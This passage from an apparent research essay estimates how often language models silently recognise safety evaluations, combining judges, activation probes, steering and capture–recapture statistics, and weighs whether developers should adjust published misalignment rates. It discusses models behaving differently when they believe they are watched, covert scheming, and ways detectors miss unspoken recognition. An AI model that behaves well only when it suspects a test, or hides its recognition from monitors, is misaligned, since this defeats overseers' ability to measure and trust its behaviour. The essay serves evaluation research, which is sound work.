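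Let *T* be the largest change that the difference between the tasks could cause by itself. The lower bound then becomes:

fall in *a* ≥ *D* − *T*

If greater harm accounts for 20 of QwQ's 33.5 points, the minimum falls to 13.5%. If it accounts for all 33.5, no evidence of recognition remains. The same correction raises an upper bound obtained by adding a statement to 100% − *D* + *T*.

Fable 5.1 can serve as a rough control in peralice's experiment. If its 4-point change had nothing to do with recognition, and the extra line had the same direct effect on Fable 5.2, then recognition would explain 23 of the 27 points, and the upper bound would rise from 73% to 77%. This estimate assumes that the two models react alike to everything except the information that they are in a test.

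A model can behave differently in two versions of a task even if it recognizes neither as a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security systems in an evaluation and believes the job is real. If it is then deployed to do a different kind of security work, it may behave differently there. Such differences between tasks could explain part of Hsu and Arnesen's gaps. Perhaps the warnings in production were clearer, or ignoring them offered less of an advantage. If so, some of the 10.2 to 37.4 points would have appeared even if the models had never suspected a test.

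Researchers can estimate *T* with edits that change a scenario's content but not how test-like it seems. Such edits take some work to find, because the cues aren't always where people expect. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed openly available models on agentic misalignment scenarios and found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Adding convincing detail around an implausible task may therefore leave recognition unchanged, in which case any change in behaviour would be an estimate of *T*. Making the task itself plausible would instead test for recognition.

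The same survey found that removing metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated awareness even in capable models. This manipulation is appealing because it leaves the task unchanged, but it also has a confound, since a model that reflects less may notice less harm. And if the researchers judged awareness by the model's remarks, they may have removed only the remarks, which is also Hua's concern about steering.

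The cleanest design would keep a real task fixed and change only whether the model sees a sign that it is being evaluated. A developer could take a Codex session in which an agent encountered a warning and replay it twice with simulated tools, adding the sign to only one replay. The code, the warning and the temptation to ignore it would be the same in both, so Hsu and Arnesen's comparison would no longer depend on approximate matching. Any flaws in the simulated tools would also affect both replays. But those flaws could reveal the test even without the sign, and the difference between the replays would then understate the effect of recognition.

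## Combining several measures into one estimate

A judge misses recognition that a model never puts into words, and a probe misses recognition that doesn't show up along its direction. If both examine the same runs, the overlap between their flags can help estimate how many cases of recognition both missed. Statisticians have used this method for about a century to count animals, patients and victims of violence. No published study seems to have applied it to test recognition, so the main example below uses invented counts.

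### What two detectors both miss

*Calculating Waterfowl Abundance on the Basis of Banding Returns* (Lincoln, 1930) proposed a way to estimate the number of ducks in North America. Suppose researchers band 5,000 ducks, and in the next season hunters shoot 600 of them, or 12%, and return the bands. If hunters shoot 5 million ducks in total that season, that is probably also about 12% of all ducks, so there are about 42 million. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture and the result the Lincoln–Petersen estimate.

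For test recognition, the judge's flags can take the place of the bands and the probe's flags the place of the hunt. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the judge flags 60, the probe flags 300, and 45 of these runs have both flags. The probe therefore caught 75% of the runs that the judge flagged. If it catches 75% of all recognising runs, its 300 flags are three quarters of the total:

60 × 300 / 45 = 400

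The recognition rate, *a*, would be 40%. Together, the two detectors flagged 315 different runs, so both missed the other 85 recognising runs. With a verbalized rate of 6%, the undercount would be 34 percentage points.

This estimate requires that neither detector ever flags a run without recognition and that the two detectors err independently, so the probe is as likely to catch a recognising run that the judge missed as one that the judge flagged. If both assumptions hold, the 95% interval from sampling error is roughly 350 to 480 runs.

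### Three answers from the same counts

Probes for test recognition do produce false flags, often many. Suppose this one flags 20% of the runs in which the model doesn't recognise the test, and the judge still makes no false flags. If *R* is the number of recognising runs, then:

300 = 0.75 × *R* + 0.20 × (1,000 − *R*)

The solution is about 182 runs, or 18%. Only 136 of the probe's flags are now correct, and the other 164 are false. This is the correction from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, except that the sensitivity comes from the overlap with the judge instead of from labelled runs.

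The probe may also be worse at finding silent recognition than recognition that the model mentions. The overlap shows only how well it does on the 60 runs with a remark. Suppose it catches 75% of those but 50% of the silent recognising runs. Outside the judge's 60 runs, the probe flagged 255 of 940. If *S* is the number of silent recognising runs, then:

255 = 0.50 × *S* + 0.20 × (940 − *S*)

*S* is about 223, and adding the 60 runs with a remark gives about 283, or 28%. The estimate rises because each silent run the probe detects now counts as two instead of one and a third.

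So the same three counts give an estimated recognition rate of 40%, 18% or 28%, depending on two numbers that can't be calculated from the counts. The table shows the estimate for other combinations of those two numbers.

| False flags among non-recognising runs | Probe catches 75% of silent recognition | Probe catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% | 46% |
| 20% | 18% | 28% |
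| 25% | 10% | 14% |

This table doesn't cover the full range. If the probe flags about 27% of non-recognising runs, false flags account for all 255, and the model never recognised a test without saying so. If the probe catches only 27% of silent recognition, the model could have recognised the test in all 1,000 runs. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only make the same three counts more precise.

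False flags by the judge also affect the estimate. Suppose 12 of its 60 flags are wrong and the probe again makes no false flags. The probe then caught 45 of the 48 genuine cases, and the estimate falls from 400 to 320.

### When the detectors aren't independent

When two detectors favour the same cases, the combined estimate comes out too low, as Lincoln's own data show. He banded 1,000 ducks near Browning, Illinois, during the shooting season, in the middle of a major hunting area. Hunters returned over 24% of the bands, compared with about 12% across the country. If every banding station had been like that one, the estimate in his example would have been about 21 million ducks instead of 42 million.

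Test recognition could easily have the same problem. An obviously artificial scenario may both prompt the model to remark on it and move the activations further along the probe's direction. Suppose a model recognises the test in 400 of 1,000 runs, 200 with obvious cues and 200 with subtle ones. The probe catches 90% of the obvious runs and 60% of the subtle ones, so it flags 300 runs, none of them falsely. The judge flags 60 runs in every row of the next table, but the split between obvious and subtle runs differs.

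| Share of obvious runs with a remark | Share of subtle runs with a remark | Flagged by both | Estimate (true number: 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 51 | 353 |
| 15% | 15% | 45 | 400 |
| 5% | 25% | 39 | 462 |
| 0% | 30% | 36 | 500 |

In the top row, both detectors are more likely to catch the obvious runs, so they overlap more and the estimate is too low. The bottom two rows show what could happen if a developer trains a model not to mention tests and the training works best where recognition is clearest. The remaining remarks then come mostly from subtle runs, where the probe does worse, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

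Recognition that neither detector can find at all is a more serious problem. If the model recognised the test in another 200 runs without showing it in its words or along the probe's direction, none of the counts would change, and the estimate would stay at 400 although the true number was 600.

Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, deal with this problem by using other data to estimate how strongly the lists depend on each other. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had estimated 7,427 killings by police over eight years from two official lists, assuming the lists were independent. Lum and Ball thought a killing that drew media attention was more likely to be on both. They measured the dependence between pairs of lists in data from Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where three or more lists were available. Applying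 similar dependence to the US lists raised the estimate to about 10,000.

Their measure is the odds ratio, which is 1 under independence and above 1 if inclusion on one list makes inclusion on the other more likely. Without false flags, the number of cases that both detectors miss is:

odds ratio × (judge only × probe only) / both

In the running example, the estimated number of recognising runs that both the judge and the probe missed is 85 times the odds ratio, because 15 × 255 / 45 is 85. An odds ratio of 2 gives a total of 485 recognising runs, and 0.5 gives about 358. The rise to 10,000 killings corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4, which would give about 520 runs, but there's no reason to expect the odds ratio for models to match the one for police records. Model organisms are a more plausible place to measure it, since their markers can reveal recognition that both measures missed.

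The organism that Donnelly and colleagues trained also allows a rough calculation with real counts. In their sample of 3,457 reasoning passages, 714 had the marker, 119 contained a remark about a test question, and 93 had both. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 119 × 714 / 93, or about 914 passages. This is 26% of the sample, the same figure that an earlier section reached by assuming that the marker misses silent recognition as often as voiced recognition, which is the independence assumption. It is unclear whether 26% is too low or too high. Exam-like cues prompt both the marker and the remarks, which would make it too low, but the training removed remarks from benchmark runs that had the marker, which would make it too high.

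When few runs contain remarks, a single run can change the estimate. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness* applied a probe and a judge to Gemma 4 31B. On 200 prompts labelled as testing, the probe flagged 173 runs and the judge found remarks in 11. If the probe flagged all 11, the estimate is 173 recognising runs. If it flagged ten of them, the estimate is 190, and if it flagged nine, 211, more than the number of prompts.

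A useless probe can also produce a very high estimate. If a probe flags 30% of the 1,000 runs regardless of recognition, it will flag about 18 of the judge's 60, and the formula will give 60 × 300 / 18 = 1,000, as if the model had recognised every test. The weak correlation that Heidari and colleagues found between probe scores and remarks would lead to estimates almost this high. Like the probe results themselves, such estimates could mean that silent recognition is nearly universal or that the probe detects something else.

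### Estimating the error rates without labels

Latent class models treat recognition as a hidden yes-or-no state and estimate the recognition rate and error rates that best reproduce the detectors' pattern of agreement. Two detectors on one set of runs don't provide enough information for this. Each run has one of four outcomes (both detectors flag it, neither does, or only one or the other does), and the four shares add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. But there are five unknowns: the recognition rate and each detector's sensitivity and specificity. Capture–recapture removes two of the unknowns by setting both specificities to 100%.

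Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that a second population can provide enough data to estimate all the unknowns. Two populations provide six numbers. If the tests have the same error rates in both, the second population adds only one unknown, its prevalence, which brings the total to six.

They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a study at a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in a separate group of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture.

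To see how a second set of runs helps, suppose researchers make the test in the 1,000-run example more realistic and run it another 1,000 times. The judge flags 12 runs, the probe flags 220, and both flag 9. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume again that the judge makes no false flags.

1. The judge's flags fell from 60 to 12. If the model is equally likely to mention recognition in both versions, four fifths of the recognition has gone.
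2. The probe's flags fell by 80. Removing all of the recognition would therefore have cost it 100 flags, leaving 200.
3. Those 200 would all be false, so the false-flag rate is 20%.
4. The probe still catches 75% of the runs with a remark (9 of 12), so the original test had about 182 recognising runs.

The second set singles out one of the three answers only if we assume that the error rates are the same in both sets. Suppose the second set consists of real conversations, where the wording is less exam-like and the probe wrongly flags only 10% of non-recognising runs. With the same amount of recognition, the probe would flag about 124 runs instead of 220. The same calculation would then give a false-flag rate of 8% and 328 recognising runs in the original test, although the true number is still 182.

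The assumption about the judge is even harder to defend. A perfect judge's sensitivity to recognition equals the verbalization share, *s*, so the assumption requires *s* to be the same in both sets. Results from Donnelly and colleagues' organism suggest that *s* varies between sets. On the multiple-choice and jailbreak versions of SG-Bench, a collection of safety tests, the organism printed the marker in about 19% of runs and made remarks in under 1%, which implies a share of about 4%. On TruthfulQA the share was about 20%. If adding realism makes a model less likely to mention that it recognizes a test, the fall in the judge's flags will exaggerate the fall in recognition.

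Hui and Walter's method also requires the two recognition rates to differ, and the detectors to err independently both among runs with recognition and among runs without it. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. A probe that reads activations can share a basis with a judge that reads text. If the probe was built from sentences about testing, or is applied after the model has written such a sentence, it responds partly to the same words as the judge.

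The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which recognising and non-recognising runs swap places and every detector is worse than chance. Researchers have to rule it out by assuming that at least one detector is better than chance. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which uses a latent class model for repeated judgments by a language model, requires the false positive and false negative rates to total less than 1. A probe whose sign reverses on some benchmarks, as happened with Nemotron3-49B, would violate that condition.

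Adding a third detector, such as a question after the run, would remove the need for a second set of runs, because three detectors on one set provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. But the detectors are even less likely to be independent. If the probe and the question both respond to an artificial-looking scenario, their shared mistakes will count as evidence that both are accurate, and the judge will appear to have missed recognition that wasn't there.

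*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies a related latent class method to panels of language-model judges and also assumes that the judges are independent once the true label is fixed. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) reject that assumption in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* because language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods. They prove that without this assumption or outside information about error rates, the models' answers are consistent with any true rate from 0% to 100%.

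### Intersecting the bounds

Outside information can be fairly weak and still be useful. Chen and colleagues show that if a detector flags a share *f* of cases, the true rate lies between these limits:

(*f* + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity ≤ true rate ≤ *f* / minimum sensitivity

In the example, suppose researchers are confident that the probe's specificity is at least 80% and its sensitivity at least 50%, including on silent recognition. Its 300 flags then imply a recognition rate between 12.5% and 60%. Applying the formula only to the 940 runs without a remark, then adding the 60 with one, narrows the range to between 14% and 57%. The range is narrower because this calculation keeps track of which detector flagged each run. In Chen and colleagues' application to toxic text, using the separate answers of three named models instead of counting votes roughly halved the width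 of the range.

Bounds from steering and from changes in realism can narrow the range further. If all the assumptions hold, the true recognition rate lies between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. The table adds invented results for the same 1,000-run test.

| Evidence | Bound on *a* | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags 60 runs | At least 6% | No false flags |
| Probe flags 255 of the other 940 | 14% to 57% | Specificity of at least 80%, sensitivity of at least 50% |
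| Steering changes misbehaviour by 11 points | At least 11% | Steering acts only through recognition |
| Removing cues changes it by 9 points | At least 9% | The task is otherwise the same, and no new cues appear |
| Stating that it is a test changes it by 45 points | At most 55% | The statement only adds recognition |

The ranges all overlap between 14% and 55%, which gives an undercount of 8 to 49 percentage points. Researchers who don't trust the probe's error rates can drop its row and report 11% to 55%. Adding the lower bounds together could count some runs twice, since steering and realism may have changed the same runs.

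Sampling error makes the intersection look narrower than it is. If three lower bounds are all truly 10%, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the three will average about 11.7%. *Intersection Bounds* (2009) develops estimators and confidence intervals that account for this. A simpler and more cautious option is to set a stricter confidence level for each bound, so that the chance that any of them is wrong stays below 5%.

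All the bounds also have to describe the same model on the same test. Anthropic's audit scores suggest a recognition rate of at least 43% for Mythos 5.2, and peralice's honeypot result implies at most 73% for Fable 5.2. These two bounds do not form a range of 43% to 73%, because the prompts were different and Fable 5.2 is a restricted version of Mythos 5.2.

Real data from Donnelly and colleagues' organism allow a proper intersection, with the marker as the behaviour that changes. The bounds in the next table follow from the organism's marker rates when it was steered in each direction and when it was told that it was or wasn't being evaluated. The researchers don't calculate these bounds.

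| Prompts | Lower bound, steering | Lower bound, told "not evaluated" | Upper bound, steering | Upper bound, told "evaluated" | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 25% | 62% | 99% | 80% | 62–80% |
| WildChat | 14% | 15% | 77% | 53% | 15–53% |
| EvalAwareBench | 12% | 11% | 55% | 41% | 12–41% |
| Triggers | 5% | 5% | 59% | 17% | 5–17% |
| HarmBench | 5% | 5% | 64% | 11% | 5–11% |

The combined estimate depends mostly on the statements, which produce much larger changes than steering and so give tighter bounds. However, the statements may have worked partly as instructions. Relying only on steering would widen the range for HarmBench from 5–11% to 5–64%.

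### When the bounds conflict

Two measures can give very different numbers without contradicting each other. For example, steering might imply a recognition rate of at least 5% while a probe suggests 40%. They conflict only when the lower bound from one is higher than the upper bound from the other.

The Triggers prompts come close to a real case. The organism's upper bound there is 17%, but the Qwen model it was built from expressed suspicion about the user's intent in 27% of runs. Even if about a fifth of those flags were false, 21% would remain. The later training might have reduced the organism's recognition, but more likely the organism often fails to print the marker for suspicions it forms by itself, as discussed earlier. In that case, the statement would have added markers to runs that already contained recognition, making the upper bound too low.

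When bounds on the same model conflict by more than sampling error can explain, at least one of the assumptions behind them must be false. Averaging the bounds would hide this. The economics paper *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) recommends finding every way to relax the conflicting assumptions just enough to make them compatible, and reporting all the resulting answers.

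Suppose steering gives a lower bound of 30% for *a*, while a statement that it is a test gives an upper bound of 20%. If side effects of steering raised the lower bound by 10 points, *a* is 20%. If the upper bound is 10 points too low, *a* is 30%. If each bound accounts for part of the 10-point gap, *a* is somewhere in between, so the range to report is 20% to 30%.

This range is oddly narrow given that something has clearly gone wrong, because it assumes the errors are only just large enough to explain the conflict. If steering damaged the model badly, the steering bound may be useless, and *a* could be anywhere from the judge's 6% up to 20%. If the statement bound is useless, *a* could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Researchers should publish these wider ranges as well, then test the assumptions directly, for example with the steering controls described earlier.

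## Should reported misalignment rates be adjusted or flagged?

If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs on a safety test, and its developer has estimated how often the model recognised the test, the developer can publish the 2% unchanged, attach a warning, or calculate what the rate would have been without recognition. That calculation requires both the recognition rate, *a*, and the recognition effect, *e*, and researchers know much less about *e*.

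### The correction and its range

Recognition can only affect the outcome of recognising runs, where the misbehaviour rate would have been higher by *e* without it. Over all runs, this gives:

rate without recognition = measured rate + *a* × *e*

The model misbehaved in 20 of 1,000 runs. If it recognised the test in 400 runs and *e* is 5 percentage points, it would have misbehaved in another 20 of those 400 had it not recognised the test. The corrected rate is then 40 in 1,000, or 4.0%.

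The table includes four recognition rates from the previous section's example. The judge's flags supported a rate of only 6%, and different assumptions about the probe produced rates of 18%, 28% and 40%.

| *a* | Corrected rate if *e* is 5 points | Possible range if *e* is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.3% | 0–8% |
| 18% | 2.9% | 0–20% |
| 28% | 3.4% | 0–30% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 0–42% |

Even if we knew that *a* was exactly 40%, the misalignment rate without test recognition could be anywhere from 0% to 42%. It would be 42% (420 of 1,000 runs) if the model recognised the test in none of the 20 runs where it misbehaved, and would have misbehaved in all 400 runs where it did recognise the test. It would be 0% if the model misbehaved in those 20 runs only because it thought nothing was real, and would still have behaved well in all the others.

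Assumptions about behaviour narrow the range much more. If recognition never causes misbehaviour, the corrected rate is at least 2%. If the recognising runs would otherwise have gone wrong as often as the rest, the corrected rate is at most:

measured rate / (1 − *a*)

With *a* at 40%, that is 3.3%, because the model misbehaved in at most 20 of the 600 runs without recognition. The 4.0% in the table is higher because a 5-point effect means that the model would have misbehaved in at least 5% of the recognising runs if it had not recognised the test. This could well happen, since the most tempting opportunities to misbehave may also look most like traps.

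The corrected rate describes the same test without recognition. It differs slightly from the rate in real use, because models sometimes suspect a test there too. If this model did so in 10% of real conversations, the recognition gap to correct for would be 30 percentage points instead of 40, and the expected misalignment rate would be 3.5%. The formula also ignores any differences between the test tasks and real ones.

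Finally, *e* may differ between runs in which the model mentions the test and runs in which it doesn't:

rate without recognition = measured rate + *v* × *e* in voiced runs + *u* × *e* in silent runs

With *a* at 40% and *v* at 6%, there are more than five silent recognising runs for each voiced one. If the effect is 5 points in voiced runs and 1 point in silent runs, the corrected rate is 2.6%. If the effect in silent runs is 15 points instead, the corrected rate is 7.4%. The corrected rate therefore depends mainly on the effect in silent runs, although most of the evidence about the effect comes from voiced runs.

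### Runs with and without a remark

The simplest way to estimate *e* is to compare runs that mention a test with runs that don't. Aranguri and the UK AI Security Institute's Bloom did this in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, which Goodfire published in May 2026. They found that models mention being tested in about 3–6% of runs and refuse harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs, according to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, which reuses their judge and some of their benchmarks.

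If that gap is the recognition effect, voiced recognition raises the overall refusal rate by at most about 1.1 points (6% of 18 points). If silent recognition has the same effect and *a* is 40%, recognition raises the rate by between 1.2 and 7.2 points.

But such a gap can appear even if recognition has no effect, because some prompts make both remarks about testing and refusals more likely. Suppose a model refuses a blatant request in 90% of 1,000 runs and mentions a test in 20%. It refuses a milder request in 30% of 1,000 runs and mentions a test in 2%. Suppose also that, for each request, it refuses equally often whether or not it mentions a test. Pooling the two requests still gives a refusal rate of 85% in runs that mention a test and 57% in the others.

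The Olmo study therefore compares runs of the same question. The gap in refusals varied substantially during training. It seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, when a model practises tasks and receives rewards, though the trend was very noisy. So an *e* measured on one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

Silent recognition biases the comparison in the other direction, because the model also recognises the test in some of the runs without a remark. If *a* is 40% and *v* is 6%, these make up 36% of the runs without a remark. If silent recognition has the same effect as voiced recognition, the measured gap is then only 64% of *e*, and a gap of 18 points would mean an effect of 28 points.

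### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can avoid differences between prompts by adding or removing remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning and letting it continue. Schoen and colleagues (2025) did this while stress-testing training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. In this kind of evidence, *e* is positive. Hobbhahn summarises it as showing that covert harmful behaviour becomes more common when researchers remove awareness and less common when they inject it.

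Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found a much smaller effect in a broader experiment. According to *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), they edited the reasoning of eight openly available models on four benchmarks and measured the change in the answers with Cohen's omega, on which 0.1 conventionally counts as small. Inserting a remark about being tested partway through the reasoning had an effect of at most 0.06, and removing one had an effect of at most 0.12. Where remarks arose naturally, the answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points.

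These results may partly reflect the choice of tests. The models rarely gave unsafe or misaligned answers on the safety and alignment benchmarks, so recognizing a test could do little to lower those rates. Schoen and colleagues studied covert actions, which a model has more reason to avoid when it thinks someone is watching.

A more general limitation is that editing changes what the model has written, which isn't necessarily what it believes. The type-hint organisms continued to behave as if in a test after researchers removed their remarks. Likewise, a model that reads an inserted remark may not believe it. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found are good evidence that the words themselves matter little in those models, but a belief the model doesn't state could still have a large effect.

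### What the model thinks the test is for

The effect also depends on whether the model identifies the test as one of safety or capability. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B refused most often after remarking that it was in a safety test, less often after remarking that it was in a capability test, and least often when it made no remark. These results come from 500 runs on each of the 55 harmful Fortress requests that drew the most remarks.

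| What the model says the user is testing | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Its capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Its safety behaviour | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| Not specified | 4.0% | 77.2% |

If these figures are read as effects, *e* is about 8 points when the model suspects a capability test and 45 when it suspects a safety test. At a recognition rate of 40%, the correction would be about 3 points if the model suspected a capability test each time and 18 if it suspected a safety test each time. Variation between prompts explains some of the difference between the capability and safety figures. When every prompt counts equally, the gap for safety remarks falls to about 35 points and the gap for capability remarks rises to about 10.

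In a follow-up experiment, the researchers took one run without a remark for each of 52 prompts, inserted a sentence into the reasoning and generated 50 continuations. The model had refused in 42.3% of the original runs. It refused in 48.8% of continuations when the inserted sentence was about testing its ability to follow complex instructions, 58.7% when it was "the user might be testing me", and 70.7% when it was about testing its ability to refuse.

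This is better evidence that the suspected purpose matters, because the inserted sentences differ only in what they say about the test. The pattern held for all but one of the 11 specific sentences. The largest contrast, 21.9 points, probably overstates the effect of a natural suspicion, since a sentence about the "ability to refuse" practically suggests the answer. The increases over 42.3% are less reliable as estimates of *e* because the researchers didn't try a sentence unrelated to testing, so the interruption itself could have made the model more cautious.

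The mix of these suspicions can also differ between models. For example, training on more coding benchmarks might make a model more likely to assume a strange request is a capability test. The correction could then shrink even if the model's recognition rate stayed the same.

### Evidence from silent runs

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the effect of silent recognition in an ordinary model. They looked for neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning, then fixed those neurons at their average activity in the rest of the reasoning. Doing this to 5,000 neurons nearly eliminated remarks about testing without reducing accuracy on general benchmarks.

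To study silent runs, they took questions from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and kept only those where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%, so about 8 points of the drop are specific to the chosen neurons. Fewer mentions of a test can't explain this, because the model made none on these questions even without the intervention.

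However, the neurons also affect refusal directly. When Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention while preserving each layer's output along a direction that controls refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned. Across all SORRY-Bench questions, they attribute only 4–10% of the drop in refusals to missing remarks, with intervals that include zero. Silent recognition accounts for at most a further 39–47%, since other internal changes could also contribute to that share.

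If about half of the 8-point drop in the silent runs was also a direct effect on refusal, silent recognition can account for at most about 4 points. In that case, *e* could be 4 points if the model recognised every question as a test, or 10 points if it recognised 40% of them. Silent recognition may also have had no effect.

Jonnalagadda added a note to the system prompt saying that the conversation was an evaluation. On prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails where the note didn't change whether the model said it recognized a test, Qwen3-235B refused 21.7 points more often with the note, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 33.9 points less often. On alignment prompts from Apollo Research, the changes were much smaller (+5.4 and −6.7 points). Four other models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Google, showed no clear change.

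The BeaverTails results come from 92 and 65 cases, and the report is a draft by a single author. Such estimates can also change a lot from one sample to another. In the report's initial sample of 63 cases, voicing recognition seemed to explain 22 points of additional refusal in Qwen3, but in a planned replication with 100 cases on new prompts, the estimate was −1.7 points.

But the opposite signs for Qwen3 and Opus 4.7 recurred in separate samples, so they are hard to dismiss. For a model like Opus 4.7, *e* could be negative on tests of harmful requests, and a positive correction would then move the published rate in the wrong direction. The same could happen on tests like the one where Hsu and Arnesen found more failures than in production.

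### Applying the effect to another test

Most of these experiments measured refusals. Misalignment tests more often count actions such as blackmail or sabotage, which usually occur at much lower rates, and there is no obvious way to convert an effect on refusals into an effect on these actions.

In the silent runs that Feng and colleagues studied, QwQ-32B complied with 53.6% of requests when they held the chosen neurons fixed and 45.5% when they held random ones fixed. If that whole difference came from recognition, a misalignment rate of 2% could be adjusted to 10.1% by adding the same 8.1 points, or to 2.4% by increasing it in the same proportion. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either method.

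Models may also have different reasons for behaving well in jailbreak tests and alignment evaluations. A commenter on the Olmo study points out that the output of a jailbreak is harmful even out of context, whereas in an alignment evaluation it is debatable whether the stakes are real. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whether or not the person asking is running a test, but sabotage in a simulated company hurts nobody. Some models might therefore be more careless when they recognize the simulation, but a scheming model would have a strong reason to hide its intentions.

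The most relevant estimate for misalignment tests probably comes from Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which implied an effect of roughly 8 to 11 points on honeypot prompts. That estimate is from one model and, as discussed earlier, could be too high or too low.

### Publishing a corrected figure or a range

Little is known about *e*, so correcting the raw rate requires an assumption. Publishing only the raw rate also requires one, because the raw rate equals the rate without recognition only if *a* × *e* is zero. That may be a poor assumption for a model that often recognises tests.

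The assumption is most harmful when developers compare models. When the UK AI Security Institute asked about the runs afterwards, Opus 4.5 classified 12.5% of them as tests and Opus 4.6 classified 45.5%. Suppose these were their recognition rates on a misalignment test and *e* was 5 points for both. If the measured misalignment rate fell from 2.0% for Opus 4.5 to 1.5% for Opus 4.6, the corrected rate would still rise from 2.6% to 3.8%.

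Someone has to choose the 5 points, and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to choose a small number. The corrected rate of "3.8%" also looks like a measurement, even though more than half of it comes from a guess. A developer who publishes a corrected rate should therefore publish the raw rate and the assumed values next to it, so that others can redo the calculation.

Sometimes the developer can avoid the guess by measuring the product *a* × *e* directly, which doesn't require separate values for *a* and *e*. If steering removes recognition from the same test and does nothing else, the change in misbehaviour is *a* × *e*, and the rate under steering is already the corrected rate. cheema is essentially requesting this measurement by asking Anthropic to measure the effect of evaluation awareness. The white-box audit scores don't provide it.

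Publishing two measured misalignment rates, one under normal conditions and one with test recognition suppressed, seems better than adjusting a single measured rate by an effect estimated elsewhere. Anthropic's honeypot results for Sonnet 4.5 come close to this, with no misaligned actions normally and a rate of at most 8–9% under steering. The steered rate still needs a label such as "with recognition suppressed", because the suppression may be incomplete or have side effects.

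If nobody has run such an experiment, a range is easier to defend than a single corrected figure. The previous section's combined bounds put *a* between 14% and 55%. If *e* is between 0 and 11 points, a measured rate of 2% becomes a range of 2% to about 8%. If *e* could be as low as −5 points, the range starts at 0%.

A range that wide may look useless, but it can still settle a decision. Suppose the developer has decided not to release a model that would misbehave in more than 5% of runs. The effect needed to push it over that limit is:

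(limit − measured rate) / *a*

With a measured rate of 2%, the effect would have to be more than 50 points if *a* is 6%, about 17 points if *a* is 18%, and 7.5 points if *a* is 40%. An effect of 50 points is larger than any in the experiments above, but one of 7.5 points is slightly smaller than the estimate for Sonnet 4.5, so nobody could rule it out. Reporting these thresholds lets readers apply their own view of *e* and see when a better estimate of *a* would change the decision.

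The same calculation is less reassuring when misbehaviour is very rare. A model might misbehave in 0.01% of runs and recognise the test in 40%. If recognition lowers the misbehaviour rate in those runs by only 0.1 percentage points, the adjusted rate is 0.05%, five times the measured figure. No current experiment can rule out an effect that small.

Discarding the runs that mention a test doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves in the runs in which the model recognized the test without saying so, as the resampling experiment by Montoya and colleagues illustrates.

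### Warnings and withheld verdicts

A developer can put a warning beside the raw figure without making any claim about the size of *e*. This also keeps results comparable between developers who would choose different corrections. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence and possible remedies, argues that unmitigated awareness compromises the validity of conclusions from evaluations. If that is right, developers should publish at least a warning.

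The warning is weak because it fits a correction of 0.1 points as well as one of 40. If every report carries it, readers will probably stop paying attention. A warning would be more useful if it included the verbalized rate, the best available bounds on *a*, and the result of any attempt to measure the effect. It should also not suggest that the true rate is higher or lower without evidence. Saying that the true rate "may be higher" would be misleading for a test in which recognition makes the model look worse.

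An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict, as Apollo Research did after receiving early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions this episode. Heidari and colleagues appear to describe the same case, without naming the evaluator or the model. They write that the evaluator declined because the model verbalized awareness often enough to make the evaluations unreliable.

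That was a reasonable decision. When a model recognises most of the runs as tests, few runs remain in which to observe how it behaves otherwise. If *a* is 80%, a measured rate of 2% is compatible with a rate of 10% among the runs without recognition. A low figure from a respected outside evaluator could have reassured people more than the evidence justified. Declining also had a drawback, because Anthropic released the model anyway, with one fewer independent assessment of its alignment.

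As a general rule, though, withholding verdicts when the verbalized rate is high would penalise models for being open. If a model mentions the test in 80% of runs, researchers at least know that it recognises the test in most of them, and they can study how it behaves when it does. A model that recognises tests just as often but mentions them in 2% of runs would receive a verdict. Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in only 2.3% of runs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, so a rule based on remarks would not have withheld a verdict. Developers could also satisfy such a rule by training models not to make the remarks.

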